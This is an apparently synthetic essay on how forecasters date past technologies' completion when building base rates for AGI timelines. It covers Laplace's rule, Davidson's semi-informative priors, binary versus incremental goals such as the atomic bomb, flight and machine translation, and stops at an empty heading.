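# Binary milestones and incremental goals in base rates for how long technologies take

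## What a duration base rate is and why the kind of goal matters

A duration base rate is a statistic, such as a median, for how long past technologies took to get from a stated start to a stated end. Forecasters use these figures to put rough dates on technologies that do not exist yet. One example is artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a person. People disagree about what building AGI still requires, so some forecasters instead ask how long earlier ambitious goals took. The answer depends on which goals they pick and on what counts as reaching each one.

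### The outside view

In *Beware the 'inside view'*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a team he put together in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making. After about a year of weekly meetings, he asked everyone to write down how long they needed to submit a finished draft to the Israeli Ministry of Education, and the guesses clustered around two years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had fared from the same point. The expert said that about 40 percent had never finished and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

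The team made its two-year guess by extrapolating from its own plan, chapters and pace, which Kahneman calls the inside view. The expert's second answer came from the outside view, which means ignoring the project's details and looking at what happened to similar projects. Those projects are the reference class, the set of past cases to which a forecaster compares a new one. Kahneman treats the close match between the expert's second answer and the actual time as a fluke. He favors the outside view because a plan can go wrong in many ways, each too unlikely to foresee, and the record of past projects already includes their effects.

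People with money at stake appear to make the same mistake. In *From Nobel Prize to project management*, the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) reports that cost forecasts for rail projects were off by 45% on average, and that forecasts for transport projects had not improved in seventy years of data. His remedy is to find a reference class of similar past projects, work out the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in that distribution. He concedes two weaknesses that matter for AGI: a good reference class is hard to find for an unfamiliar technology, and the method can miss outcomes outside all precedent.

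Kahneman's expert had an easy job in one respect. A draft either reaches the ministry or it doesn't, so anyone could say which teams had finished and when. (He also remembered the teams that gave up. A median over finished projects alone would have left them out.)

### Two kinds of goal

The first atomic detonation, like the textbook, is an example of a binary milestone. Nobody had detonated an atomic device before the test in the New Mexico desert in July 1945. People either have reached a binary milestone or have not, and most observers accept the same completion date.

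Machine translation, by contrast, is an incremental goal, one that people approach by degrees with no agreed point of completion. Researchers took it up in the middle of the twentieth century, and the output went from barely usable, to good enough for the gist of a web page, to good enough for much business correspondence. Anyone who wants to include it in a table of durations has to supply an end-date rule, a stated test for when the goal counts as achieved, and two sensible rules can give dates decades apart.

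### Counting failed years

The fullest use of duration base rates for AGI is Tom Davidson's 2021 model in *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, written for the grantmaker then called Open Philanthropy. Davidson defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He asks the reader to imagine going into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth meeting from which people usually date the field. Once a year, the reader receives a message with the inputs to AI research, such as the number of researchers and the amount of computation, and "the binary fact that we have not yet built AGI". Davidson then asks what probability of AGI by some later year would be reasonable.

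In the simplest version, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance *p* of producing AGI. By the end of 2020 there had been 64 trials and no successes. Dividing successes by trials gives a chance of zero for 2021, which can't be right for something nobody has shown to be impossible.

The classic fix is Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* failures, smaller values get more weight, in proportion to (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and the average of *p* is 1/(*n* + 2). For AGI in 2021, that average is 1/66. Over the sixteen years from 2021 to 2036, the yearly chances combine to 16/81, or about 20%.

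The same rule is far too optimistic, though, when applied from the beginning. With no trials yet, it sets the chance of success at 1/2. A guest at Dartmouth in 1956 who used Laplace's rule would have given AGI even odds within a year and a 91% chance within ten. Highly ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly, and people knew this at the time. The rule's later estimates are also too optimistic, because 64 failures only partly offset the initial optimism.

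Laplace knew that his rule left out relevant knowledge. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902 in English), he takes five thousand years of recorded sunrises and gets odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun will rise tomorrow, then adds that anyone who understands why it rises should be far more confident. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) traces this reservation through later writers. Augustus De Morgan, who promoted Laplace's work in England, held that the rule gives only a minimum probability, which other knowledge can raise. For AGI, every year so far has been a failure, and we also know that hard projects take a long time, so another failed year is more likely than the rule implies.

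Davidson's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a shorter companion piece, illustrates the point with a building that has stood for a month. By Laplace's reasoning, it should stand for about another month. Nobody believes this, because everyone has a duration base rate for buildings, meaning they know roughly how long buildings last.

The answer also changes with the length of a trial. If the Dartmouth guest had counted months instead of years, the estimated chance of AGI within ten years would have been 99%. In *A time-invariant version of Laplace’s rule*, Sevilla and Erdil (2022) give a version that doesn't depend on the unit of time. After *T* years with no success, the chance of none in the next *t* years is *T*/(*T* + *t*). This version is still optimistic, because 64 years without AGI give a 20% chance of it in the next 16, by 2036. Sevilla and Erdil say their version gives poor guidance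 when there is good reason to expect a long wait.

### Davidson's replacement

Davidson keeps the constant, unknown chance and changes the starting belief. Laplace's starting point is equivalent to having seen one success and one failure before the first real trial. Davidson calls these virtual observations. He usually keeps the single virtual success and adds many more virtual failures, *N* − 1 of them, so that the chance of success in the first year of serious effort is 1/*N*. This is the first-trial probability. After *n* failed years:

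chance of success next year = 1/(*N* + *n*)

For a longer stretch, multiply the chances of failing in each year. The first factor is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n*), the next is (*N* + *n*)/(*N* + *n* + 1), and so on. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it. For *m* years what remains is (*N* + *n* − 1)/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1), and taking that from 1 gives:

chance of success within *m* more years = *m*/(*N* + *n* + *m* − 1)

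With *N* = 300, *n* = 64 and *m* = 16, the formula gives 16/379, or 4.2%, which matches Davidson's table. Setting *N* = 2 gives Laplace's 16/81. The median wait at the outset, also from the formula, is *N* − 1 years.

| First-trial probability | Median wait, counted from 1956 | Chance of AGI in 2021–2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 20% |
| 1/50 | 49 years | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 8.9% |
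| 1/300 | 299 years | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.5% |

The lower the first-trial probability, the less the failures matter. Sixty-four years of failure reduce Laplace's yearly chance from 1/2 to 1/66, but they reduce a starting chance of 1/300 only to 1/364. Six decades without success hardly surprise someone who expected to wait centuries. Davidson concludes that the failure to build AGI by 2020 can't by itself justify a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036. Within the model, only someone who thought at the start that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years would arrive at a probability that low.

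The number of virtual successes, which sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting belief, matters much less. Halving it lowers the 4.2% figure to 3.6%.

A better *N* doesn't fix another problem with Laplace's rule. As Wagenmakers and colleagues explain, the rule gives zero probability to a pattern that never breaks, which here means that AGI is certain to arrive eventually. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed reserving some initial probability for the unbroken pattern. Davidson does this in his final estimate, whose central case starts with a 10% chance that AGI is impossible. In the yearly model with a first-trial probability of 1/300, the 64 failures would raise that 10% only to about 12%. With Laplace's 1/2 they would raise it to 88%, which is another sign that 1/2 was a poor starting value.

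The assumption that the chance of AGI stays constant over time looks like the model's worst, since AGI seems less likely to have arrived in 1957 than in 1970. Davidson agrees, and tried versions in which researchers must complete several steps first. These give much lower chances in the early years. After a few decades, their chances are within a factor of two of the simple model's, provided the forecaster claims no knowledge of how many steps remain. That condition matters a lot, because many people think they do know something about the remaining steps.

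### Where the first-trial probability comes from

The forecast now depends mostly on *N*, which duration base rates are used to set. If half of all comparable projects succeeded within 50 years, *N* is 51 and the chance of AGI in 2021–2036 is about 12%. If the median is 100 years, *N* is 101 and the chance is about 9%. So a decision about when an older technology was "finished" affects the forecast for AGI.

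Davidson draws on four reference classes. He gives most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He lists past examples of these and takes a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50 from this class. Technologies have transformed work and society much more rarely. He counts only two such transformations, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions, and derives a ceiling of 1/130 from them. He sets another ceiling of about 1/100 because scientists were pursuing other transformative technologies in 2020, and a method that predicted many of them would arrive within a decade would not be credible.

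The remaining class is notable mathematical conjectures. A proof is close to an ideal binary milestone. The research group AI Impacts had found that an open conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being solved in the next year of work. Davidson says he has better data for this class than for any other, but he calls it the least informative of the four because he doubts that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

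His preferred range for the first-trial probability is 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central figure. He calls all the supporting arguments fairly weak and thinks a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three or more in either direction. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), an otherwise helpful guide to the model, mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%, which is the chance of AGI by 2036. A first-trial probability of 4% would put that chance at about 15%.

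### The 2021 forecast

Davidson's overall estimate of the chance of AGI was 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100, with a range from 5% to 35%. The 2036 estimate is about twice what calendar years alone give, mostly because he also counted trials in other ways. A typical research field grows by about 4% a year, so he counted each 4% growth in the number of AI researchers as one trial. His preferred source put that growth at 11% a year, which means nearly three trials a year and raises the 2036 estimate to 8%. Counting by the computation used to develop the largest AI systems, which was growing faster still, gives 15%. He then averaged across the methods, gave less weight to those that implied AGI should already exist, and included the chance that AGI is impossible.

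The forecast probability of success by a fixed year falls with each year of failure. In the yearly formula, the denominator depends only on the final year, so each failed year lowers the numerator by one. Eight more failed years after 2020 reduce the forecast for 2036 from 16/379 to 8/379. Davidson found a similar drop in the full model, where assuming no AGI by the end of 2028 roughly halved the probability for 2036. The calculation leaves out partial progress, so the forecast falls however much AI systems improve in the meantime.

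These estimates require someone to mark each year as a success or a failure. That is easy for an atomic bomb, but two careful people could disagree about which decade ended the run of failures in machine translation, and therefore about *n* and every statistic built on it. Before trusting a number like 8%, we need to know how much the medians, and the first-trial probabilities that forecasters take from them, change when some of the past goals have no agreed end. We also need to know whether AGI will have a completion date or arrive by degrees, as machine translation did.

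## Sorting goals by where their completion date comes from

A forecaster who lists past technologies can find a completion date for almost any of them in an encyclopedia. Some of these dates record a physical event, while others record a committee's ruling or the year somebody began selling a product. The source of a date affects how likely another careful person is to agree with it, and whether it is evidence of sudden progress. A date can come from a physical threshold, a threshold on some second quantity, a convention, or the point at which people start to find a thing usable. Some goals have no date.

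### A physical threshold

An atomic bomb works by a chain reaction. A neutron splits a nucleus, which releases more neutrons that split other nuclei. In a small piece of uranium or plutonium, too many neutrons escape and the reaction dies out. Above a critical mass, which depends on things like shape and density, the reaction sustains itself. Because this threshold is physical, nobody had to decide whether the July 1945 test counted as an atomic bomb.

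The bomb also brought a jump in explosive power. The usual measure is relative effectiveness, the mass of TNT that does the same work as one unit of the explosive. Chemical explosives went from about 0.5 to about 2 over roughly a thousand years. Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki, reached about 4,500. In *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, AI Impacts calculates that this jump equals about seven thousand years of progress at the earlier rate. Other ways of estimating the earlier trend give more than three thousand years.

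Katja Grace (2015) argues in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that the jump in explosive power from TNT to Fat Man came mostly from the move from chemical to nuclear energy, rather than from the critical mass threshold. That threshold is the point at which a single pile of uranium goes from nearly inert to extremely reactive as someone adds material. Even if bombs had grown steadily stronger between the discovery of fission in 1938 and the first detonation, each of those years would have brought roughly a thousand years of progress at the old rate.

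The energy figures support this. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, also from 2015, Grace lists TNT at 4.6 megajoules per kilogram and uranium in a breeder reactor at about 80 million. The list has nothing between compressed hydrogen, the best chemical store at 142, and tritium, the weakest nuclear one at over 500,000.

Grace uses the critical mass only to explain why nobody built feeble nuclear bombs first. A commenter objected that feeble ones are possible. A bomb made from reactor-grade plutonium can blow itself apart early and release less than a kiloton, and the United States later built the Davy Crockett, with a yield of about 10 tons of TNT. Another reader replied that the Davy Crockett is much closer to other nuclear weapons in power per kilogram. The dating doesn't depend on who is right, because the chain reaction makes the date sharp. The large jump comes from the energy gap.

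Even a physical completion date applies only to its own goal. For the goal of cheaper explosive power, rough estimates show no leap in value for money in 1945. AI Impacts estimates that each extra bomb in 1946 cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, in 2014 dollars, against about $10,500 for TNT itself, though the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. Spreading the cost of the whole wartime program over the nine bombs built by then raises the figure to about $111,000 a ton. *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* gives a similar account of wartime manufacturing costs and dates the large saving over firebombing to around 1950, once the stockpile had grown. In *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, AI Impacts suggests there may have been no leap because people search hardest for small improvements on the measures they care about most, so those measures tend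 to move smoothly.

A sharp physical threshold in a phenomenon doesn't guarantee that a goal based on it has a definite completion point. Mercury loses all electrical resistance below 4.2 kelvin, but the goal of finding superconductors that work at higher temperatures has no temperature at which it is complete. The record rose to about 30 kelvin by 1986, passed 90 the next year and reached about 125 by 1988.

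Even when a technology has a clear completion date, its duration can be uncertain because the start is vague. Leo Szilard patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1934, chemists split uranium in 1938, and the Manhattan Project began in 1942. The atomic bomb, completed in 1945, took eleven, seven or three years depending on which of these counts as the start. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who surveyed the timelines of eight established technologies in 2020 and looked briefly at many more, counted 34 countries that had tried to get the bomb. Nine succeeded, taking 14 years on average, with a standard deviation of 13. Some of that spread reflects differences in effort. Sempere found that Switzerland's program consisted largely of committees and reports, and it is hard to say when a country like that started trying.

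### A threshold on a second variable

In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified First World War bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in about 16 hours. Until then, ships had been the fastest way to cross the Atlantic. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) lists the flight at 106 knots, about four times the speed of the fastest liners, a jump equal to 351 years of progress at the earlier rate.

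Grace attributes the jump in the Atlantic speed record to airplanes' range, not to a sudden gain in their speed. The Wright brothers' 1903 airplane had a top speed of about 30 miles an hour, which ocean liners reached as a record average in 1909. If that airplane could have crossed the ocean at full speed, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, a modest lead. But early airplanes flew only hundreds of feet, and the crossing needed about 1,600 miles. Airplanes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record, which counts only completed crossings. When their range reached 1,600 miles in 1919, the record rose all at once to reflect those sixteen years of gradual gains.

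The airspeed records fit this account. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* covers 1903 to 1976 and shows nothing unusual around 1919. Its only jump worth more than ten years of progress came in 1956 and was worth 19 years. AI Impacts took the records from Wikipedia without checking them, but only a very large error could hide a jump worth three centuries of progress.

So 1919 is a perfectly good completion date for "fly the Atlantic without stopping". It is poor evidence that aviation advanced abruptly.

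The same pattern appeared in August 1957, when the Soviet R-7 became the first missile to fly an intercontinental distance. Until then, the fastest way to deliver a weapon across the Atlantic had been a piloted aircraft. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in long-range military payload delivery* gives the previous record as 288 knots, for a 1945 airliner. It estimates the R-7's speed at roughly 10,000 knots, a jump equal to about 500 years of progress at the previous rate. The R-7's exact speed is uncertain, but the conclusion holds because a slow missile could not have flown that far.

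A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so its speed determines how far it goes. Ignoring air resistance and the curvature of the Earth, a projectile that leaves the ground at 45 degrees with speed *v* lands at a distance *R* = *v*²/*g*, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. Its horizontal speed is *v*/√2. Putting these together:

horizontal speed needed to cover distance *R* = √(*gR*/2)

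For 1,600 miles this comes to about 7,000 knots, roughly 24 times the old record. AI Impacts also works backward from a jump of a hundred years, which would require the missile's horizontal speed to be below 2,314 knots. A missile that slow would come down within 300 kilometers.

Grace adds that the jump was not inevitable. If rockets had improved only as fast as airplanes, airplanes might have been just as fast by the time a rocket could cross. But someone plotting rocket speeds in the early 1950s could have seen the jump coming. Goals of this kind usually have a gradual trend behind the sudden date, and a forecaster can plot it.

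### A convention

The well-known date of the first airplane flight, December 17, 1903, depends on how "first flight" is defined, though most people would class the event with the first atomic detonation as a clear binary milestone. The National Air and Space Museum's *1903 Wright Flyer* credits the Wright brothers with the first heavier-than-air machine to carry a pilot in powered, sustained and controlled flight. "Heavier-than-air" excludes the French balloonists of 1783, "powered" excludes the glider pilots, and "sustained" and "controlled" exclude several people who had left the ground under power before the Wrights.

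American Scientist's *First in Flight?* (2003) describes two of them. Clément Ader's steam-powered machine rose a few inches and hopped about 165 feet near Paris in 1890. Augustus Herring fitted a compressed-air engine to a glider and covered 73 feet along a Michigan beach in 1898, in front of a newspaper reporter. Put next to the Wrights' own flights, the record looks like this:

| Date | Machine | Distance | Time in the air | Claim |
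|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 1890 | Ader's *Eole* | about 165 feet | not recorded | left level ground under power |
| October 1898 | Herring's powered glider | 73 feet | 8 to 10 seconds | powered flight by a glider |
| December 1903 | Wright Flyer, first flight | 120 feet | 12 seconds | sustained and controlled |
| October 1905 | Wright Flyer III | over 24 miles | 39.5 minutes | practical airplane |
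| 1906 | Santos-Dumont's airplane | about 720 feet | about 21 seconds | first officially certified flight |

Ader's hop was longer than the Wrights' first flight. Distance and duration increased enormously over these fifteen years or so, but mostly after 1903. The Wrights' achievement in December 1903 was control, which also comes in degrees, and they kept working on it until 1905.

The usual tests for a first airplane flight are reasonable. In Air & Space Magazine's *Who Flew First?*, a Smithsonian curator explains that the earlier machines could neither stay in the air nor be controlled by the pilot, and that people generally consider both necessary for a genuine flight. Those abilities also mattered for later progress. Ader's next machines failed, and the aviation historian Tom Crouch judges that Herring had reached a technological dead end. Still, American Scientist acknowledges that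 picking one day out of a continuum of advances "may be a little arbitrary".

Institutions keep such dates fixed. When the Wright estate sent the Flyer to Washington in 1948, the contract let the executors take it back if the Smithsonian ever recognized an earlier aircraft as capable of powered, sustained and controlled flight with a man on board. The Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), which ratifies aviation records, wrote its rules after the early Wright flights. The Straight Dope's *the wright stuff* explains that those rules forbid help with take-off, such as the derrick the Wrights used for some flights, and that the first flight the FAI certified was Alberto Santos-Dumont's in 1906. Many Brazilians still credit Santos-Dumont with the first flight.

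The rules can also change. Yuri Gagarin did not land with his spacecraft in 1961, which at first raised doubts about whether the flight could qualify for a record. The FAI (2021) recounts that it amended its rules and ratified the awards. "First human in space" is still a safe date to put in a table because almost everyone agrees about what matters, but a forecaster can't count on such agreement for a technology that people are still arguing about.

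Contests give clearer completion dates, because the sponsor sets the test before anyone passes it. In the 1970s the US defense research agency DARPA funded five years of work on a machine that could understand at least 1,000 spoken words. Carnegie Mellon's Harpy system met that goal in 1976 with a vocabulary of 1,011 words, decades before most people found any use for speech recognition.

### A usability threshold

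The completion date for speech recognition as a whole is less definite because it depends on a judgment of quality. Sempere's timeline starts in 1952 with a Bell Labs machine that recognized spoken digits. In 1962, IBM showed a machine that understood 16 words. Dragon Dictate (1990) required users to pause after every word, and IBM's MedSpeak (1996) was the first commercial product to handle continuous speech. Google announced voice search in 2008, and Apple announced Siri in 2011. Sempere's impression is that these two systems and their rivals from Microsoft and Amazon, both announced in 2014, were the first good ones.

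The change felt sudden to users, even though the technology had been improving for sixty years. Sempere's explanation is that going from 55% to 75% leaves the technology laughably bad, though in a different way, while going from 75% to 95% takes it from unusable to used everywhere. The percentages are only illustrative, and Sempere thinks machine translation followed the same course.

Simple arithmetic shows why this could happen. If the percentages are the share of words a system gets right, and errors are independent, a ten-word request comes through without a mistake 0.3% of the time at 55% accuracy, 6% at 75%, and 60% at 95%. The first twenty-point gain in accuracy adds about five points to the share of requests that work, and the second adds more than fifty. Real errors tend to cluster, and a request can still work despite a wrong word, so the true curve will differ, but any task that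 needs many things to go right at once will behave somewhat like this.

The resulting date is a range of years, and it depends on the user. A doctor with a fixed vocabulary and many notes to write might have found dictation software worthwhile in 1996, while someone who wanted to ask a phone for directions had to wait another decade or more. Optical character recognition, software that reads printed text, is an even clearer example. Sempere had assumed that it became good in the 2010s and was surprised to find that it was already pretty good by the mid-1970s. Its first users were blind people, and even a clumsy reading machine is very useful to someone who otherwise depends on braille. The general public encountered the technology later, when it was included in ordinary office software.

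A coder can still use an approximate date. If most observers would put the change between 2008 and 2014, the uncertainty is small next to a sixty-year duration. It becomes serious when different groups of users give dates decades apart.

### No date at all

Weather forecasting has been useful to some people for more than 150 years. In 1854 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier showed that the telegraph could have been used to warn of a storm in the Black Sea, and the Paris Observatory started a storm service the following year. *The Times* printed daily forecasts from 1861, and by April 1862 newspapers were mocking them. In 1950 the ENIAC computer produced a remarkably accurate 24-hour forecast that took about 24 hours to compute. Practical computer forecasting began in 1955, and then satellites, better mathematics and faster machines improved it year after year.

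A table could list any of these years as the end of the project, and none is a natural choice. Sempere opens the survey with a remark about how forecasts went from being joked about to being taken for granted: "I can’t figure out when the change happened."

Contact lenses are much the same. Sempere counts from 1888, when people could wear Adolf Fick's glass lenses for a couple of hours. Plastic lenses came in 1939, and smaller ones that people could wear for up to 16 hours a day came in 1949. Soft lenses and materials that let oxygen through followed in the 1970s and 1980s. After that, Sempere had trouble telling real advances from marketing, and found no point at which the lenses had "become good".

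A coder could set a numerical threshold for contact lenses, such as "wearable for 16 hours", which gives an end date of 1949 and a duration of 61 years. That rule is legitimate, but the coder chose it, and another coder who cared about comfort or price would choose differently. Each improvement in contact lenses attracted some more users, so no group of years stands out as the completion date, unlike with speech recognition, where the users together supply a rough one.

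The border between these two cases is blurry, and the evidence for where particular technologies fall is thin. Sempere used no particular method to choose the examples, relied heavily on Wikipedia, and drew "no sweeping conclusions". A historian with sales figures might find that contact lenses had a takeoff after all. The survey does at least show that an informed person can search a technology's history for a completion date and not find one. A forecaster who keeps only the goals with dates will drop such cases without noticing.

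### What a first version is worth

A precise completion date can still mislead if what was completed was of no use to anyone. Rick Korzekwa (2022), who spent several years studying technological history at AI Impacts, reports in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* that the first version of a new device or capability is nearly always terrible. The first steamship to cross the Atlantic was slower than a fast sailing ship. On the first nonstop transatlantic flight, Alcock and Brown took the shortest reasonable route and crash-landed. The first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save the first patient, and the first laser's spot was too dim to photograph for publication.

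Korzekwa's explanation is that an engineer who wants to be first improves the one or two qualities the milestone demands and sacrifices the rest. To get a bomber across the ocean, you optimize for range and give up the ability to carry bombs. Theodore Maiman won the race to build a laser while competitors pursued designs that had clearer practical value but were much harder to get right.

Korzekwa says the sample is biased. Most of the cases came to AI Impacts as candidates for sudden jumps, and the selection favored advances with clear measures of progress. Korzekwa also had not tested the patterns statistically, and gave about even odds that at least one of the essay's four main claims was mostly wrong. But there is a good causal explanation for this claim, and the examples come from very different fields.

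The atomic bomb, which was a usable weapon from the start, is the clearest exception Korzekwa knows of. Korzekwa argues that the Manhattan Project had to produce something useful quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so its engineers solved many practical problems before they tested anything. Without those pressures, they would probably have first built a test device that was useless as a weapon.

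A commenter disagreed strongly, arguing that the hard part was getting enough fissile material, that physics determines how much a bomb needs, and that a weaker test device would have been neither practical nor desirable. Korzekwa replied that the less useful version would have been bigger and heavier rather than weaker, since one early plutonium design would not have fitted on an aircraft. The commenter responded that Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb, was heavy and inefficient and had hardly any moving parts, but still outclassed every conventional bomb.

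Korzekwa granted that this was fair, but said Little Boy contained roughly a billion dollars' worth of enriched uranium, a strong reason to get it right the first time. By Korzekwa's account, the laser's physical advantage over other light sources is at least as large as the bomb's over TNT, and the first useful laser was about as simple as Little Boy. But the very first laser was nearly useless, because another attempt cost so little.

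The laser shows that a huge physical advantage isn't enough to make a first version useful. It doesn't show that wartime urgency made the difference for the bomb, and both sides agree that scarce material mattered. Part of the dispute is over what counts as the first version. In December 1942, physicists in Chicago ran the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium that produced about half a watt. If the goal was to release nuclear energy in a chain reaction, the pile was the first version, and it fits Korzekwa's pattern very well.

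The commenter raised this sort of worry about steam engines. The rest of the technology's timeline depends on whether someone dates the first steam engine to antiquity or to Thomas Newcomen's eighteenth-century engine. Another commenter thought steam was Korzekwa's best example. Newcomen's predecessors built nearly useless devices, Newcomen's engine was worth having only for pumping out coal mines, and engines good enough for locomotion took until about 1800.

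For most technologies, then, the date in the encyclopedia marks a demonstration. How long usefulness takes after that varies a great deal:

| Goal | Demonstration | Useful version |
|---|---|---|
| Transatlantic telegraph | 1858 cable, failed after three weeks | 1866, lasting cable |
| Powered flight | 1903, 12 seconds | 1905, over half an hour |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919, crash landing | 1950, 312,000 air passengers in the year |
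| Laser | 1960, very dim | within 18 months, eye surgery |

The Wrights spent the two years after their first powered flights improving their airplane. A museum official in ASME's *The Birth of Practical Aviation* calls the 1903 machine a "proof of concept" that flew four times on one day. The U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission's *1905* describes the work that followed, including a bad crash in July 1905 that led the brothers to nearly double the size of the elevator and move it farther from the wings. The US government still turned them down, and by the end of 1905 neither Britain nor France had bought an airplane from them.

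Flying across the Atlantic became routine long after the first airplane crossing in 1919. Air & Space Magazine's *The Dawn of Transatlantic Flight* dates mass air travel over the ocean from a 1945 landplane service whose first flight carried 12 passengers. The date of the first crossing would therefore have been a poor answer for someone in 1900 who wanted to know when people would routinely fly to Europe.

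This affects AGI forecasts because Davidson's definition of AGI includes a cost requirement. Software that matched people at every cognitive task but cost a thousand times as much to run would be an impressive demonstration, but it would not meet that definition. Since a demonstration is easier to achieve than AGI in this sense, a base rate built from demonstration dates will tend to make the wait for AGI look too short.

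### Questions to ask of a goal

Someone building a table of durations can put these questions to each entry before writing down a year.

1. What is the goal, in words that a stranger could check? "Flight", "non-stop flight across the Atlantic" and "routine passenger flight across the Atlantic" are three entries with three dates.
2. Is there a physical level below which the thing does not happen at all? If so, the end date is firm, though the start may not be.
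3. Does the record admit only candidates that pass some other test, such as range? Keep the date, but plot how the candidates were improving before they qualified.
4. If the date marks a "first", who set the test, and did they set it before or after the event? Write down the nearest rival and its date.
5. If the date is when the thing became good enough, good enough for whom? Record the earliest and latest years that a reasonable user might give.
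6. Did the event produce something useful, or only show that it could be done? Where the two dates differ, record both, and compare AGI with the one that matches the definition of AGI in use.
7. Would a second coder, working alone, choose a year close to yours? If you doubt it, mark the goal as incremental and leave the end date open until you have written a rule for it.

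## Dating the completion of a goal that improves gradually

Machine translation has a better-documented start than most technologies. In July 1949 Warren Weaver, a director at the Rockefeller Foundation, sent about 30 acquaintances a memorandum suggesting that the newly invented digital computer could translate between human languages. Hutchins (1999), in *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949*, calls it probably the most influential publication of the field's early days. Weaver (1949) wrote in the cover note that he worried about "the probable naivete of the ideas here presented".

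A coder could date the start earlier than 1949. Weaver had already suggested the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener in a 1947 letter, and inventors in France and the Soviet Union had patented mechanical translation aids in 1933. But 1949 is a sensible choice because Hutchins (1997) credits Weaver's memorandum of that year with effectively launching research in the United States. An earlier start would add at most 16 years, while the possible end dates are more than seventy years apart.

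### Candidate end dates

In January 1954 Georgetown University and IBM showed reporters in New York a computer that translated a few dozen Russian sentences into English. The program had a vocabulary of 250 words, and its makers had picked the sentences carefully. They expected machine translation to be solved within three to five years. In 1966 an advisory committee to the US government concluded that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators, and most American funding ended.

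In 1977, METEO, a system developed at the University of Montreal, began translating Canadian weather forecasts from English into French. It handled close to 80,000 words a day, so people were relying on it. It worked because forecasters use a small vocabulary and a few sentence patterns, and it would not have been useful for translating a newspaper.

Google launched its free translation service in 2006. The software learned statistical patterns from human translations of documents from bodies such as the United Nations. It accepted text on any subject, though the quality of its translations varied widely. In 2016 Google switched to neural networks. Its engineers reported that errors fell by an average of 60% on a test of simple, isolated sentences, and many users noticed the improvement. In 2018 a Microsoft team announced that its system had matched professional translators on Chinese news.

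Counting by calendar year from 1949, these events give the following durations:

| End date | Event | What had happened by then | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Georgetown demonstration | A computer had translated some chosen sentences | 5 years |
| 1977 | METEO | People used it daily in one narrow field | 28 years |
| 2006 | Google Translate | Anyone online could try it on any text | 57 years |
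| 2016 | Neural translation at Google | A new method had made far fewer errors | 67 years |
| 2018 | Microsoft's parity claim | A system had tied with professionals on one test | 69 years |
| Not yet | None | Machines match professionals in all languages and kinds of text | more than 77 years |

The longest duration is over fifteen times the shortest, though none of them rests on a historical mistake. The 2018 date looks the most promising for a forecaster who cares about matching human ability, so it deserves scrutiny.

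### The 2018 parity claim

Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft tested their translation systems on about 2,000 sentences from WMT, an annual conference where research groups translate the same new texts (*Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, 2018). Bilingual crowd workers scored from 0 to 100 how well a single English translation conveyed the meaning of a Chinese sentence, without knowing where the translation came from. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for the machine and those for professional translators. Its best systems met that definition.

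Such a definition is easier to meet when the test is less sensitive. Careless raters add noise, which hides real differences. Tests that show raters one sentence at a time also miss any error that is noticeable only in the context of the surrounding text.

Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, therefore asked professional translators to choose between Microsoft's output and the human version. When the raters judged the accuracy of single sentences, they preferred the machine's version 50% of the time and the human version 41%, a gap that chance could explain. When they judged the accuracy of whole documents, they preferred the human version by 52% to 37%. They preferred the human version for fluency whether they saw sentences or documents. One reason for the shift in accuracy ratings is that a machine working sentence by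 sentence might give the same phone service a different name each time it came up, which a rater who saw only one sentence could not notice.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Antonio Toral and colleagues found another problem with the test set. About half of its Chinese sentences had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translators did better than the machine.

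Later work with better raters supports the critics. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) had professional translators mark every error and its severity in entries from the 2020 conference, and the human translations ranked first by a large margin. The conference's own ratings, which came partly from crowd workers, agreed poorly with the translators' ratings. *Toward More Effective Human Evaluation for Machine Translation* (2022) gives the expert scores, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst). For Chinese to English, the language pair in Microsoft's claim, the best human translation scored 3.43 and the best machine translation 5.03. For English to German, the scores were 0.75 and 2.02.

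So 2018 is a poor date for expert parity in translation. That year, crowd workers reading one sentence at a time rated a machine's translations as equal to professionals', but few people who ask when machines caught up with translators have that test in mind.

### Translation since the rebuttals

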